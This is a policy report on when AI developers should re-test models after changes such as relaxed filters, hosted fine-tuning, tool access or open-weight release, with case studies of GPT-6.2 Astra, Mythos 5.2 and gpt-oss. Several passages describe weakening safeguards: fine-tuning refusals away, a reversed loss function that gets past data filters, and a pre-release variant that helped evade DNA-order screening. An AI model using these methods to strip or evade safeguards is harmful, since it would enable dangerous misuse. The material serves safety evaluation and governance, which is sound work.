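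Small gains can also add up. Suppose the invented biology model, which scored 44% against a threshold of 50%, receives four updates that each add two points. Reviewers could reasonably call each gain insignificant, since a two-point rise is hard to distinguish from chance on a test of 1,000 questions, but together the gains bring the model to 52%. To catch this, the developer should compare each version with the threshold and with the last version it fully assessed, rather than with the version just before it.

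In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework to cover safeguards across training and deployment. It was still using the framework in September, when its *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Under such a rule, further training would call for a new assessment even if nobody outside the company gained access. OpenAI was still developing a framework to apply the idea.

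### Naming the conditions in advance

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company plans to meet its legal obligations in Europe and California. When it published the document in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Under the newer document, OpenAI also keeps a useful record, for each model covered, of why the risks are acceptable and the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which that justification may no longer hold. These are lapse conditions, like those in a safety case. The framework gives general examples: further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, new uses or integrations that materially increase risk, and serious incidents. Readers of a system card may never see the conditions for a particular model.

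The *Frontier Governance Framework* also shows that OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. The footnote in the *Preparedness Framework*, however, presumes that derived models have not crossed it. These approaches are compatible if the original model was far below the threshold. If it fell short by only a point or two, the more cautious approach should also apply to models derived from it.

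The safety and security chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires signatories to record lapse conditions. Signing the Code is voluntary, and signatories can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Before putting one of the most capable models on the market, a signatory sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees such models. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable, state how large a safety margin the company has allowed, and describe what would undermine the explanation.

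The margin has to allow for testers failing to draw out the model's full capabilities, capability gains after the assessment, and people bypassing or disabling safeguards. The company must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the fully elicited model, which separates claims about what the model can do from claims about how well the safeguards work. Signatories provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. These could help the AI Office notice problems such as a model scoring badly because it kept refusing.

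A signatory must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification has been materially undermined. The Code gives several examples:

- One of the conditions that the company listed in advance has occurred.
- The model's capabilities, tendencies or "affordances" have changed materially, for example through further training, new tools or more computing power per answer.
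- People use the model, or build it into other systems, in materially different ways.
- The model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
- New findings cast doubt on the old tests, or better testing methods have appeared.

The company can reuse the parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate, so a sound test of an adversarially fine-tuned model can support several later decisions about access.

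A company that deliberately changes a model must finish the new assessment before customers get the changed version. For other triggers, it has a "reasonable amount of time" after learning of them. Publishing the weights lets other people alter the model but does not itself change it, so a company might argue that it can publish first and update the report later. That reading would defeat the purpose of the update, because nobody can recall published weights. It also conflicts with the Code's instruction to interpret every measure in light of the aim of assessing and reducing serious risks. A company can avoid the dispute by listing publication of the weights among its lapse conditions and promising to reassess the model beforehand.

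OpenAI's summary of the Code's update rule covers fewer kinds of change than the rule itself. For its most capable models, a signatory must send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months. One exemption applies if the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances have all stayed the same. OpenAI mentions only capabilities, and considers an update unnecessary if they "have not materially changed". A model that gained new tools, or that customers could now fine-tune, might therefore meet OpenAI's condition without qualifying for the Code's exemption. OpenAI calls the document a public summary of its European framework, so the full text may be stricter.

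### How the rules compare

The second version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* ties tests to access more explicitly than OpenAI's policy does. If Meta is considering releasing a model's weights or offering a fine-tuning API, it trains the model on the dangerous subject to try to find an upper bound on its capabilities. Meta assumes that attackers will use jailbreaks and elaborate prompts against an ordinary API. If the weights are open or the API allows fine-tuning, it also considers attackers who train the model further.

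In cybersecurity, the risk rating can depend on the form of release. Meta starts with simple hacking challenges and gives the model ten attempts at each. If the model solves fewer than 75% in every category, Meta rates it "moderate or lower" for that deployment scenario. Suppose each attempt through an API has a 9% chance of success. If the attempts are independent and the challenges equally hard, the model will solve about 61% of them within ten attempts. If fine-tuning raises the chance per attempt to 13%, it will solve about 75%. Meta would then provisionally rate the model "high" for open release and delay that release until it had run more realistic tests, but the model could keep its lower rating for the API.

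Elsewhere, Meta defines a moderate model as one that could not contribute substantially to a catastrophe "across plausible deployment and development scenarios". By this definition, a moderate rating would already cover any plausible open release. The two passages are hard to reconcile, so anyone who wants to publish the weights should check which scenarios the testers considered.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act focuses more on disclosure. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must also publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one, and their framework must explain how they decide that a modification is substantial. So a developer that publishes the weights of a model it already sells through an API might not have to publish a new report, since the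 model is neither new nor modified, though its own framework could still require one.

| Rule | What can trigger a new assessment | What the assessment involves | Who decides | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Fine-tuning, open weights or major new features, if an old report no longer applies; unexpectedly large capability gains | Automated tests of every covered model, with elicitation matched to expected access | Its Safety Advisory Group decides whether the rule applies and gives advice; company leaders decide on release | For major deployments, the scope of testing, the results and the reasons for release |
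| Meta, *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* | A new model, much more training, tools that materially raise dangerous capability, or a move from closed to open release | Training in the dangerous subject before open weights or a fine-tuning API | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk | A preparedness report, with updates |
| Anthropic, Level 3 commitments of 2025 | A significantly new form of access, such as fine-tuning; a change that could weaken the safety argument; at least once a year | A fresh look at the factors the company monitors, with no specified test | A responsible officer, for new forms of access | Risk reports every three to six months, since 2026 |
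| Google, model cards and *Frontier Safety Framework* | A revised model, for which Google may add evaluations | Inherent risk first, then the risk left after mitigation | Google | Model cards and safety reports |
| EU Code | Listed lapse conditions, or material changes in the model, its tools or its use | A full risk assessment, reusing whatever still applies | The developer, subject to review by the AI Office | A summary, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
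| California's law | A new or substantially modified frontier model | Whatever the developer's own framework requires | The developer | The framework and a transparency report |

Meta and OpenAI explicitly mention open release. Meta's rule is the most useful of these for the decision to publish the weights because it specifies what the testers must do.

### Five changes

The developer of the invented biology model wants to switch off a classifier for vetted laboratories. The model's 44% score came from a helpful-only variant with no classifiers, so the result still applies and the developer doesn't need to repeat the test.

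For a model above the threshold, the classifier was part of the case for release. Under OpenAI's framework, the company could instead argue that the people who get access will not misuse the model. That argument would need different evidence, such as identity checks, proof that banned users can't easily open new accounts, and a gradual rollout with monitoring. The Code requires the Model Report to describe each version on the market and how its safeguards and risks differ, so the version with fewer filters needs its own description. OpenAI's framework does not specify how many users a company can approve before vetted access becomes a different kind of deployment, although approving 20 laboratories that staff know personally is very different from approving 20,000 companies that filled in a form.

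**Adding tools.** If the developer of the biology model adds the database of laboratory protocols, it should repeat the biology test with the database connected. It doesn't need to repeat the test if it adds a calendar.

The Code lists access to additional tools as a possible material change, and OpenAI lists significant new features. Meta names biological analysis and code execution among the additions that may require a new preparedness report, but it presumes that a model keeps its old rating after "non-material" tool integration, even if the tool increases a dangerous capability somewhat. That presumption is reasonable when the model has a wide margin but risky when the margin is narrow. Under any of these rules, a tool's name isn't enough to decide whether a new assessment is needed, so a short test with the tool attached is better evidence than a discussion of whether the tool is material.

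Customers also connect their own tools to the model. A rule triggered by product launches would miss this because the developer has changed nothing. The Code's trigger for materially different use can cover it if the developer monitors how customers use the model.

**Offering hosted fine-tuning.** OpenAI lists fine-tuning among the changes that can make old reports inapplicable. Its only example of fine-tuning during tests concerns the release of weights, but its general rule on expected access implies that hosted fine-tuning needs such tests too, and Meta says this explicitly. For the biology model, the developer would have to train the helpful-only variant on the kind of data a customer could upload, and try to get harmful data past its own checks.

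OpenAI's footnote covers models that "we" fine-tune, so it is unclear whether it applies to models that customers fine-tune on OpenAI's servers with data they choose. The footnote's presumption makes sense when a company knows what it is teaching a model and why, but much less sense when a customer chooses the data, so customers' models should fall outside it. Running expert tests on every customer's model would be impractical. The developer can instead assess the service once, using the most dangerous training it would allow, and repeat the assessment if it loosens the limits on data or training time.

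**Distilling a model.** In distillation, a developer trains one model, usually a smaller one, to imitate another. If the original scored 44% without refusals, the copy will probably score about the same or lower, so OpenAI's footnote is a sensible default. The default is weaker if the copy also had other training, because it may combine what it learned from both. The footnote doesn't apply if the original was above the threshold. The copy might still be below the threshold, but only testing the copy can show that.

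The Code has a related shortcut for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. A company that uses the shortcut has to justify it in the Model Report, which is better than a silent presumption. Even a weaker copy can create a new risk if it is small enough to run on a single computer, because far more people can retrain it than could retrain the original. If the developer plans to publish the copy's weights, it should fine-tune the copy adversarially, regardless of how the original scored behind an API.

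**Publishing the weights.** The helpful-only score doesn't show what further training adds, so OpenAI and Meta would both have to test that, as OpenAI did before it released gpt-oss. Under the Code, safeguards must be robust enough for the chosen release strategy and may have to withstand fine-tuning attacks, for example. The Code also suggests withholding the weights at first and widening access in stages.

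The Code's rules for the period after release don't suit open weights well. If risks become unacceptable, a company should restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, which is impossible once people have their own copies. The Code's security measures for a model also stop applying once its weights are public, since there is nothing left to steal. The developer can still update its report and warn people, but the assessment before release has to find the risks that monitoring and later updates could address in a hosted model.

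### Who decides that a change is significant

Words such as "significant", "material" and "plausible" leave room for judgement, and the developer is the first to exercise it. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. The company's leadership appoints the group's members and can make decisions without it. A board committee can review those decisions, and the board can reverse them. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer oversees testing and mitigation and also approves deployment.

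There are good reasons to leave companies some discretion. Requiring a full assessment after every change to a prompt or a tool would waste experts' time on trivial cases, and a fixed list would soon miss new kinds of access. Insiders also know things about a model that a regulator would take months to learn. But the people who decide whether a change is material often have a launch date to meet. One remedy in the Code is to assign risk monitoring to an executive who does not run research or products, which partly satisfies its rule on responsibilities. That executive can challenge a convenient judgement, although the product side may still make the final decision.

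The public may learn little about a decision that no new assessment is needed. OpenAI publishes information about major deployments, but a decision that its framework doesn't cover a new feature produces no test results to publish. OpenAI employees can request a summary of test results and of the group's recommendations. Under the Code, signatories keep track of key decisions in their risk assessments and must show them to the AI Office if it asks, but the public has no right to see them.

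Developers could remove much of the vagueness by defining these words precisely when they first report a result. For the biology model, the developer might define a material change as any change that brings the automated score to 46% or higher, adds a tool that retrieves laboratory methods, allows any form of customer training, or releases the weights. These limits would be somewhat arbitrary, and the developer might have to revise them as tests improve. But staff could apply them without guessing what "material" means, and an outside reader could check whether the company had followed them.

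## Re-testing before relaxing safeguards or offering fine-tuning

A developer that keeps a model's weights can loosen the safeguards for 20 customers, watch what they do, and tighten them again. Mistakes do less harm than they would with open weights, so the re-test can be smaller. The developer still has to establish how much help someone could get once a particular protection is gone, and what will stop people who should not get that help.

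Loosening a single filter can let many more questions through. When Anthropic updated Fable 5's biology safeguards in August 2026, the system handed biology questions to a weaker model about 85% less often. The company wanted to stop getting in the way of people who asked about symptoms or lab results. If the system had been handing over 1,000 questions a day, it would now hand over 150, and the developer would need to know whether any of the other 850 were dangerous. To find out, the developer has to send a set of harmful requests through the old and new filters and count how many more get through. Another capability test would not help, because the model is the same.

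### GPT-6.2 Astra under three sets of safeguards

OpenAI gave SecureBio access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, about three weeks before the public release. SecureBio tested the model with its production safeguards, with the biology classifiers off, and in a "railfree" variant that also lacked the trained refusals. All the variants came from the same checkpoint, so differences between them should reflect the safeguards. When SecureBio assessed GPT-5.5 earlier that year, OpenAI switched off the API's biological filtering for the whole assessment, so SecureBio could measure what the model knew but not how well the filtering worked.

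After correction for refusals, the first variant with classifiers off scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, against an expert baseline of 21.6%, and about the same on a newer version that is harder to pass by shortcuts. The four variants that SecureBio plotted all scored between about 59% and 62%, as one would expect if the safeguards hide knowledge without changing it. SecureBio saw no distinct step change from GPT-6 Astra. The new model gained about three points in virology but did worse on molecular biology and on a test of highly specialised knowledge.

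The more important finding was that the first pre-release variant of GPT-6.2 Astra was willing to try to get round the software that DNA manufacturers use to screen orders for dangerous sequences. With the classifiers off, it refused only 2.1% of requests on SecureBio's test of this ability, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused every request under the same conditions. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused 100%.

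| Configuration | Requests refused on the screening-evasion test | Access decision it informs |
|---|---|---|
| Production safeguards | 100% | Offering the ordinary product |
| Biology classifiers off, first variant | 2.1% | Letting approved users work without the classifiers |
| Biology classifiers off, updated variant | 100% | The same decision, after the fix |
| Railfree | 0% | Offering a version that refuses less, or fine-tuning that may weaken refusals |

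Testing only the finished product would have missed the problem, because every variant with production safeguards refused every request in the assessment. The classifiers provided nearly all the protection. That might have been tolerable for ordinary customers, but SecureBio points out that someone may get past the classifiers with a jailbreak, or a developer may switch them off for trusted users. If an approved laboratory had used the first variant without classifiers, there would have been almost no protection on this task.

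The railfree variant scored 69.8% on the task, slightly below the 72.8% of railfree GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI already treats the model as having reached its High threshold in biology, so nobody needs this score to rule out the argument that the model is safe because it lacks the capability. The score roughly indicates how much capability users could reach if both layers fail, and it is the right starting point for deciding whether to offer hosted fine-tuning.

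Counting refusals slightly understates the first variant's safeguards, because the model sometimes replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and then kept helping. SecureBio thinks that this can reduce the direct risk but that the help could still transfer to dangerous sequences. Such answers are neither safe nor harmful, so testers need a separate category for partial help.

Even with the updated score of 100%, the model might still comply with some requests. If it refuses all 100 requests in a test, its true compliance rate could still be as high as 3% at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts has about a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. If the model refuses all requests in a test of 1,000, the upper limit falls to about 0.3% and the attacker's chance to about 14%.

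How a developer makes such a fix affects which decisions it supports. Refusals trained into the weights remain wherever the model is deployed, at least until someone fine-tunes it. If the developer adds a standing instruction instead, a customer who writes the system prompt may be able to override it. And a model that has learned to refuse one kind of request may still help with others. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* used a broader test, BioTIER, which mixes harmless, dual-use and high-risk questions. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of the high-risk questions, compared with over 90% for the best models, and properly answered 99% of the safe ones. A developer should publish both figures, since a model could refuse every high-risk question by refusing to discuss biology at all.

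### One model sold as Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2

Mythos 5.2 is the same model as Fable 5.2, offered to organisations approved through Anthropic's Life Sciences or Cyber Verification Program. According to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), which quotes the system card at length, Mythos's safeguards are looser than Fable's, mainly in biology and cybersecurity, but have not been removed. Mythos is therefore closer to an API with fewer filters than to SecureBio's railfree variant.

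Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, based its risk assessment on the Mythos configuration. Anthropic concluded that the model had reached CB-1, the first of its two biology thresholds, and, with some uncertainty, that it had not reached the second, CB-2. It later decided that version 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either. Because Anthropic tested Mythos, the looser configuration, the finding on CB-2 covers Fable too.

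The positive finding on CB-1 has different consequences for the two products. Fable's users are strangers, so Anthropic needs safeguards that hold up against people who want to do harm. For Mythos, it lowers some of those safeguards and relies more on knowing who the customers are. Evidence that Fable's classifiers are strong doesn't show that knowing the customers makes up for the lowered safeguards on Mythos.

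Part of the evidence on CB-2 came from an exercise in which people used Mythos 5.2 to work on one of two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other about rare earths. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 of the 16 in the rare-earth scenario said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found the model very capable at reviewing literature and analysing data but poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

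The model seems to speed experts up without yet giving them a workable plan, and Mowshowitz agrees with the decision on CB-2. The result is less reliable for wider access, though, because the teams reported significant operational problems that Anthropic thought might come from the products and tools they used. If so, an approved customer with better software would not have those problems. Before relying on the low feasibility scores, a developer should repeat at least part of the exercise with the tools its most capable customers are likely to build.

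### What stands in for the missing filters

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company offers two kinds of cybersecurity access because the skill that lets a defender find and fix a weakness also lets a criminal exploit it. Anthropic's general models block most cyber work, but vetted security professionals can get versions with fewer blocking classifiers. Since October 2026 the programme has had three tiers, each of which includes Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos. How much cyber work Opus 5.5 allows therefore depends on the user's access, so evaluators should report the tier with any test result for it.

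OpenAI was careful to note that its published cyber results for GPT-6 Astra reflected "Daybreak Blue" access, which is for vetted users, and "not the default production configuration". Readers can therefore take the scores as evidence about the model as approved users access it.

Vetting customers partly replaces filters, and monitoring catches some of the misuse that vetting misses. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), the company's safeguards team looks for violations and can warn users or slow, limit, suspend or end their access. The policy also covers people who reach Claude through cloud companies and resellers. But suspending an account helps only if somebody notices the misuse in time, and Anthropic's classifiers were missing from its contractors' platforms for almost a year before they ran there. A developer should check monitoring separately on every route approved customers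 can use to reach the model.

Vetting can also fail. Someone might lie on the application, an honest laboratory might employ one dishonest person, or a thief might steal the laboratory's login. To measure these risks, red-teamers would have to submit false applications, or misuse an approved test account and time how long staff take to cut it off. Trying to talk a chatbot into answering cannot measure them. If a dangerous task takes 20 days and staff need two to act, vetting and monitoring together may be better protection than a filter that a good jailbreak defeats in an afternoon, but they are much worse for a task that needs a single answer.

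### Hosted fine-tuning

Vetted access changes who meets the safeguards, while hosted fine-tuning changes the model behind them. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety practices, recorded what three of the largest developers let customers train:

- Anthropic offered only Claude 3 Haiku, an older and smaller model, through Amazon's cloud service Bedrock.
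- OpenAI offered three versions of GPT-4.1, and also o4-mini by a different method, reinforcement fine-tuning.
- Google offered several Gemini models through its Vertex AI service, including Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These lists are a year old and the companies may have changed them since, but they show two approaches. Anthropic and OpenAI kept their strongest models of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, off the lists. Google let customers train Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model the Institute was using to assess the company. Offering an older model is an easy precaution, because it may be far enough below a threshold to stay there after customers train it. The developer should still measure how far training raises the score, because the old result came from older elicitation methods and the margin may be smaller than it looked.

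For the Anthropic and Google services, the Institute records that safety mitigations are "in place". Its entry covers which models customers can train and whether protections exist, so it doesn't show how dangerous a customer could make one of those models. The phrase could refer to a filter on the training data, a check on the finished model, or classifiers on its answers, and each needs a different test. To test a data filter, the developer can hide harmful examples among ordinary ones and count how many get through. For the finished model, it can repeat the refusal and capability tests and compare the results with those of the original model. It also has to check whether its classifiers still detect harmful answers after training has changed the model's style. Researchers have repeatedly found that customers can get around such checks and weaken a hosted model's protections, sometimes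 with data that looks harmless.

The training method affects what a provider's checks can detect. In ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the customer uploads examples of good answers, which the provider can read. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model writes its own answers and a grader scores them. A harmful goal may appear only in the grader, so the provider has to inspect the grader too.

Tinker, the service run by Thinking Machines, gives customers still more control by letting them bring their own data, loss functions and training loops. A loss function is the formula that determines what training rewards, and by reversing it a customer could train a model away from the examples it sees. A collection of polite refusals would pass a filter for harmful data, but training on it with a reversed loss function could teach the model to stop refusing. Inspecting data is therefore a weak safeguard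 for a service like this, and the developer should rely more on testing the resulting models and monitoring how people use them.

Thinking Machines' essay on open weights does not specify the checks the company runs on customers' data or models. The company did publish the result of one relevant study. Before releasing the weights of its Inkling models, it trained them to comply with harmful requests and found no new help with weapons or cyberattacks. That result also supports offering hosted fine-tuning of the same models, but only against the concern that fine-tuning will remove their refusals. It is weaker evidence about a customer who trains them on virology papers.

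The company admits that it has not settled what evidence should justify moving from one stage of access to the next, and plans to publish criteria. In the meantime, it suggests offering fine-tuning to vetted defenders before the general public. This is sensible if the developer uses the early stage to learn something. But it will learn little about what a bioterrorist could do with the service from fifty security companies that fine-tune a model to find bugs.

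### A procedure for the re-test

A developer that hosts its model could re-test it in this order:

1. Write down the change. Name the protections that will go and those that will stay, the people who will get access, and anything they can do that earlier users could not.
2. Look up the last capability result. If its testers had at least as much freedom as the new users will have, the model and tools are the same, and the likely attackers are no stronger, reuse the score and go to step 5.
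3. Set the pass marks before anyone sees a new score, one for capability and one for the safeguards.
4. Measure capability on the checkpoint that customers will get, with refusals and classifiers off and with the customers' tools attached. For hosted fine-tuning, first train this variant on the most dangerous data the service would accept, by every method on offer.
5. Compare the score with the threshold. If it is below by more than the margin for error, an inability argument covers the change. If not, the decision depends on the safeguards, and steps 6 and 7 become essential.
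6. Attack the safeguards in the exact configuration that the new users will get. Count full help, partial help and refusals, and count harmless requests that the system wrongly blocks.
7. Test whatever replaces the lost protection, such as identity checks, monitoring or the power to close an account.
8. After any fix, repeat every test that the fix could affect, with new requests that the people who made the fix have not seen.
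9. Admit a small group first, publish a scope statement, and decide what would make the company withdraw the access.

OpenAI's testing of GPT-6 Astra is a useful precedent for step 6. OpenAI re-ran jailbreaks from earlier testing rounds to make sure they no longer worked, then set newer automated attackers on the model. Re-running old jailbreaks catches only old problems that have come back, so the newer attackers were needed to find new ones. OpenAI also trained the model to refuse more when the company has flagged a user as high risk. Testers of a system like this should use ordinary accounts as well as flagged ones, because a careful attacker will try not to be flagged.

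Suppose the developer of the biology model that scores 60% without refusals wants to switch off the classifiers for approved laboratories, and follows this procedure. The score is above the 50% threshold, so the case depends on safeguards. The developer decides in advance that the model may help with at most 1% of harmful requests, before counting the effect of vetting and monitoring. The model helps with 30 out of 400, or 7.5%. After more training, it helps with none of the same 400, but it helps with 12 of 400 new requests, or 3%. Without step 8, the developer would have reported 0%. Because 3% is over the limit, the model has failed, and the laboratories have to wait or accept a version with some classifiers still on.

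The procedure takes time, and a developer with a launch date may be tempted to cut it. SecureBio delivered preliminary findings on GPT-6.2 Astra four days after getting access. It received updated launch candidates on 6 November and finished its report a week later, four days before the release. That was enough time to find a serious gap and check the fix on the test that had revealed it, but it would have been very little if the fix had failed.

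### Signs that a re-test was inadequate

Outsiders can see some of a test's weaknesses. If nobody can tell what score would have counted as a failure, the test may have had no way to stop the release. Mowshowitz makes this complaint about CB-2, where the numbers went up and Anthropic judged that they had not gone up enough, but readers do not know how much would have been enough. A company may have good reasons to weigh several kinds of evidence together, but it could still name in advance a result that would make it stop and investigate.

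The tested model may also differ from the one on sale. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, tested Mythos 5.2 for its ability to do AI research and dated its observations 23 September, almost seven weeks before the launch. It also identifies the snapshot, which it calls "Model 3 Early" in another report. Readers can use those details to ask Anthropic what changed before the launch.

Outside testers' independence and access also matter. METR discloses that Anthropic could review and edit its summary before METR approved the final text. SecureBio promises to say publicly when it lacked the access to assess something properly, so its silence is better evidence of adequate access than silence from a tester whose contract forbids such complaints. If a company cites an outside test to support removing a filter, the test deserves less weight when the testers saw only the production version.

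A very low capability score can also be a sign of a flawed test, because removing refusals can damage a model. If the version without refusals also does worse than the ordinary model on harmless biology questions, the developer should make a better version and test again. A fine-tuning test may be flawed too if training on dangerous material doesn't raise the model's score. The model may have had nothing to gain, or the testers may have trained it badly. To find out, they can use the same training method to teach it a harmless subject it doesn't know. If it fails to learn that as well, the test doesn't show what a competent customer could teach it.

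## Adversarial fine-tuning before an open release: OpenAI's gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025, it trained copies of the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking. It then tested whether either copy reached the High threshold in its Preparedness Framework. This is the most detailed published example of adversarial fine-tuning before an open release.

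Developers of earlier open models had usually estimated the potential for harm by reporting how often the model refused unsafe requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* criticizes this approach because refusal rates describe the model as released, and a determined attacker will change it. OpenAI also ran the ordinary tests, and its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the default version of the larger model stayed below the company's indicative thresholds for High capability in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity and in AI self-improvement. The fine-tuning study was meant to find out whether the biology and chemistry result and the cybersecurity result would still hold after an attacker modified the model.

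### The assumed attacker and the training

OpenAI imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data, and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker could train gpt-oss a good deal further but could not build a model of the same quality from scratch. That limit makes sense because anyone who could build such a model would gain little from downloading one.

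The budget alone does not establish the limit, though, because an attacker at the top of the assumed range could pay for a training run like that of gpt-oss-120b. That run took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, or about $8 million at $4 an hour. Such an attacker would mainly lack the data, the expertise and the money for all the experiments that come before a successful run.

In other ways the test favored the attacker. OpenAI used its most effective methods of reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own graded attempts. It also used specialist datasets that it said a novice probably could not have assembled. The result is therefore a cautious estimate of the risk from a novice working alone.

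OpenAI trained the model to stop refusing by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and with a little tuning the model kept its scores on a general science test, so this training should not have weakened its answers as crude methods do. To make the model more capable at dangerous tasks, OpenAI trained one copy on biology tasks with a web browser and another on hacking challenges with a command-line terminal. It described these methods only in outline and did not release the trained copies.

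OpenAI also tested a version of the model with its refusals removed but no extra training in biology or hacking. This let OpenAI separate the effect of removing refusals from the effect of the extra training, which a single before-and-after comparison would have combined.

### Biology

OpenAI used four main biology tests of its own. The table compares the model after biology training with human experts.

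| Test | What the model has to do | Expert baseline | Model after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Write long answers about the five stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the baseline |
| Tacit Knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions about things that people usually learn in the laboratory | 63% for an expert at the 80th percentile, 80% for the experts' most common answer | Between the two |
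| ProtocolQA | Find the error in a published laboratory procedure | 42% for the median expert, 54% for a stronger baseline | Below both |
| TroubleshootingBench | Find the error in an unpublished procedure | 36.4% for an expert at the 80th percentile | Below the baseline |

The released model scored 0 on Gryphon Free Response because it refused to answer. After the training it passed the expert baseline.

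The other three tests cover ordinary laboratory work and their questions do not sound malicious, so the model seldom refused and the results were informative even with the safeguards on. A developer that wants to reuse an old biology score should first check how the questions were worded, because a low score is evidence about the model's knowledge if the questions sound harmless, but may reflect only refusals if they are openly dangerous.

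OpenAI attributes most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and adding a web browser, and a smaller part to the specialist training. Testing a helpful-only variant with a browser would therefore have come fairly close to the worst case OpenAI found, at much lower cost. But OpenAI could know this only because it did the specialist training, and another model might gain more from such training.

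Fixing faulty procedures was the exception. Early experiments had shown that the model was furthest behind experts at this task, so OpenAI had o3, one of its hosted models, plant errors in existing procedures and trained gpt-oss to find them. The model still fell short on ProtocolQA. TroubleshootingBench, which OpenAI built for this study, is a useful second check because nobody can look up the answers. Scientists with PhDs wrote out procedures that they had used themselves and that were not online, then described what went wrong when someone performed a step badly. Twelve other experts answered 52 of the benchmark's questions to set the baseline.

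OpenAI also had many copies of the model answer each multiple-choice question and took the most common answer. This did not raise the scores, which suggests that the model's wrong answers came from missing knowledge rather than chance.

SecureBio ran four more tests, on virology, molecular biology, dangerous human pathogens and rare expert knowledge. On average, the trained gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528, an open model from China, with browsing. SecureBio also set longer design tasks and probed the models by hand. In that work, the trained gpt-oss was less reliable than o3 and went into less depth.

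OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High in biology, so if gpt-oss does no better than o3 even after an attack, it should be below High too. On OpenAI's own tests, the fine-tuned model scored below o3 on every test except Tacit Knowledge, where it led by one point. In the model card, which uses the release version of gpt-oss, o3 came first on that test too, so the one-point lead probably meant nothing.

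This argument depends on the judgement that o3 was below OpenAI's High threshold in biology, and o3 was close to that threshold. METR, which reviewed the study's methods, notes that o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four biology tests and missed it only on ProtocolQA. In July 2025, a month before the gpt-oss release, OpenAI began treating another model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

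### Cybersecurity

OpenAI trained the hacking copy on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to find a hidden string by breaking into a test system or decoding a message. The challenges were at high-school or college level, apart from some with no difficulty rating. OpenAI saved the professional-level challenges for the final test. The model could browse the web, but OpenAI blocked every site it found that contained solutions, and it saw no cheating.

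After the training, scores on the professional challenges rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error, and stayed about three points below o3's. OpenAI also tested the trained model on five simulated computer networks (cyber ranges), where it had to chain several steps into a complete attack. It scored 0% without hints, as did every other model OpenAI tried. With hints, some models succeeded according to OpenAI's study, but none did according to its model card.

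The biology copy had improved mostly by losing its refusals and gaining a browser, and neither helped with hacking. Removing refusals made no difference because the original model had never refused a task in OpenAI's cyber tests. The trained model did not try to use the browser 74% of the time, and browsing turned up something that helped it make progress on the task only 4% of the time.

The model failed mostly because it waited too long for slow commands, misread tool output, ignored hints, and dropped promising approaches too early, rather than because it lacked hacking knowledge. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to work through long tasks with tools, so it was not surprised that training on a few hundred more challenges did not fix these problems.

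Poor training probably does not explain the flat result. The same kind of training worked in biology, and OpenAI tried several other methods in cybersecurity. It trained gpt-oss to imitate successful solutions by a precursor of o3, and had the model propose several next steps and choose the best. No method added more than four points.

For hacking, the ordinary test of the released model predicted the fine-tuned model's score well. A developer with a similar model could reasonably use such a result to estimate what an attacker could achieve by training it on more capture-the-flag challenges. The result would be a less reliable guide to what an attacker could achieve by building better software around the model, since such software can correct poor time management and lost hints. OpenAI used simple tools, and it cites research in which performance improved with software that tracks progress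 and hands parts of a task to other copies of the model.

The 0% scores on the cyber ranges are weaker evidence than they appear. A model that scores 0% before and after training may have improved a lot without completing the whole attack. It may also have failed by chance. If a model fails 30 independent tries at a scenario, its true success rate could still be almost 10% at the usual 95% confidence level, and at that rate an attacker with 12 tries would succeed about 70% of the time. The true rate is unlikely to be that high in all five scenarios, but some attackers would need to succeed in only one.

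OpenAI did estimate what persistence could achieve on the professional challenges. It fitted this curve to the model's scores:

pass@k = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

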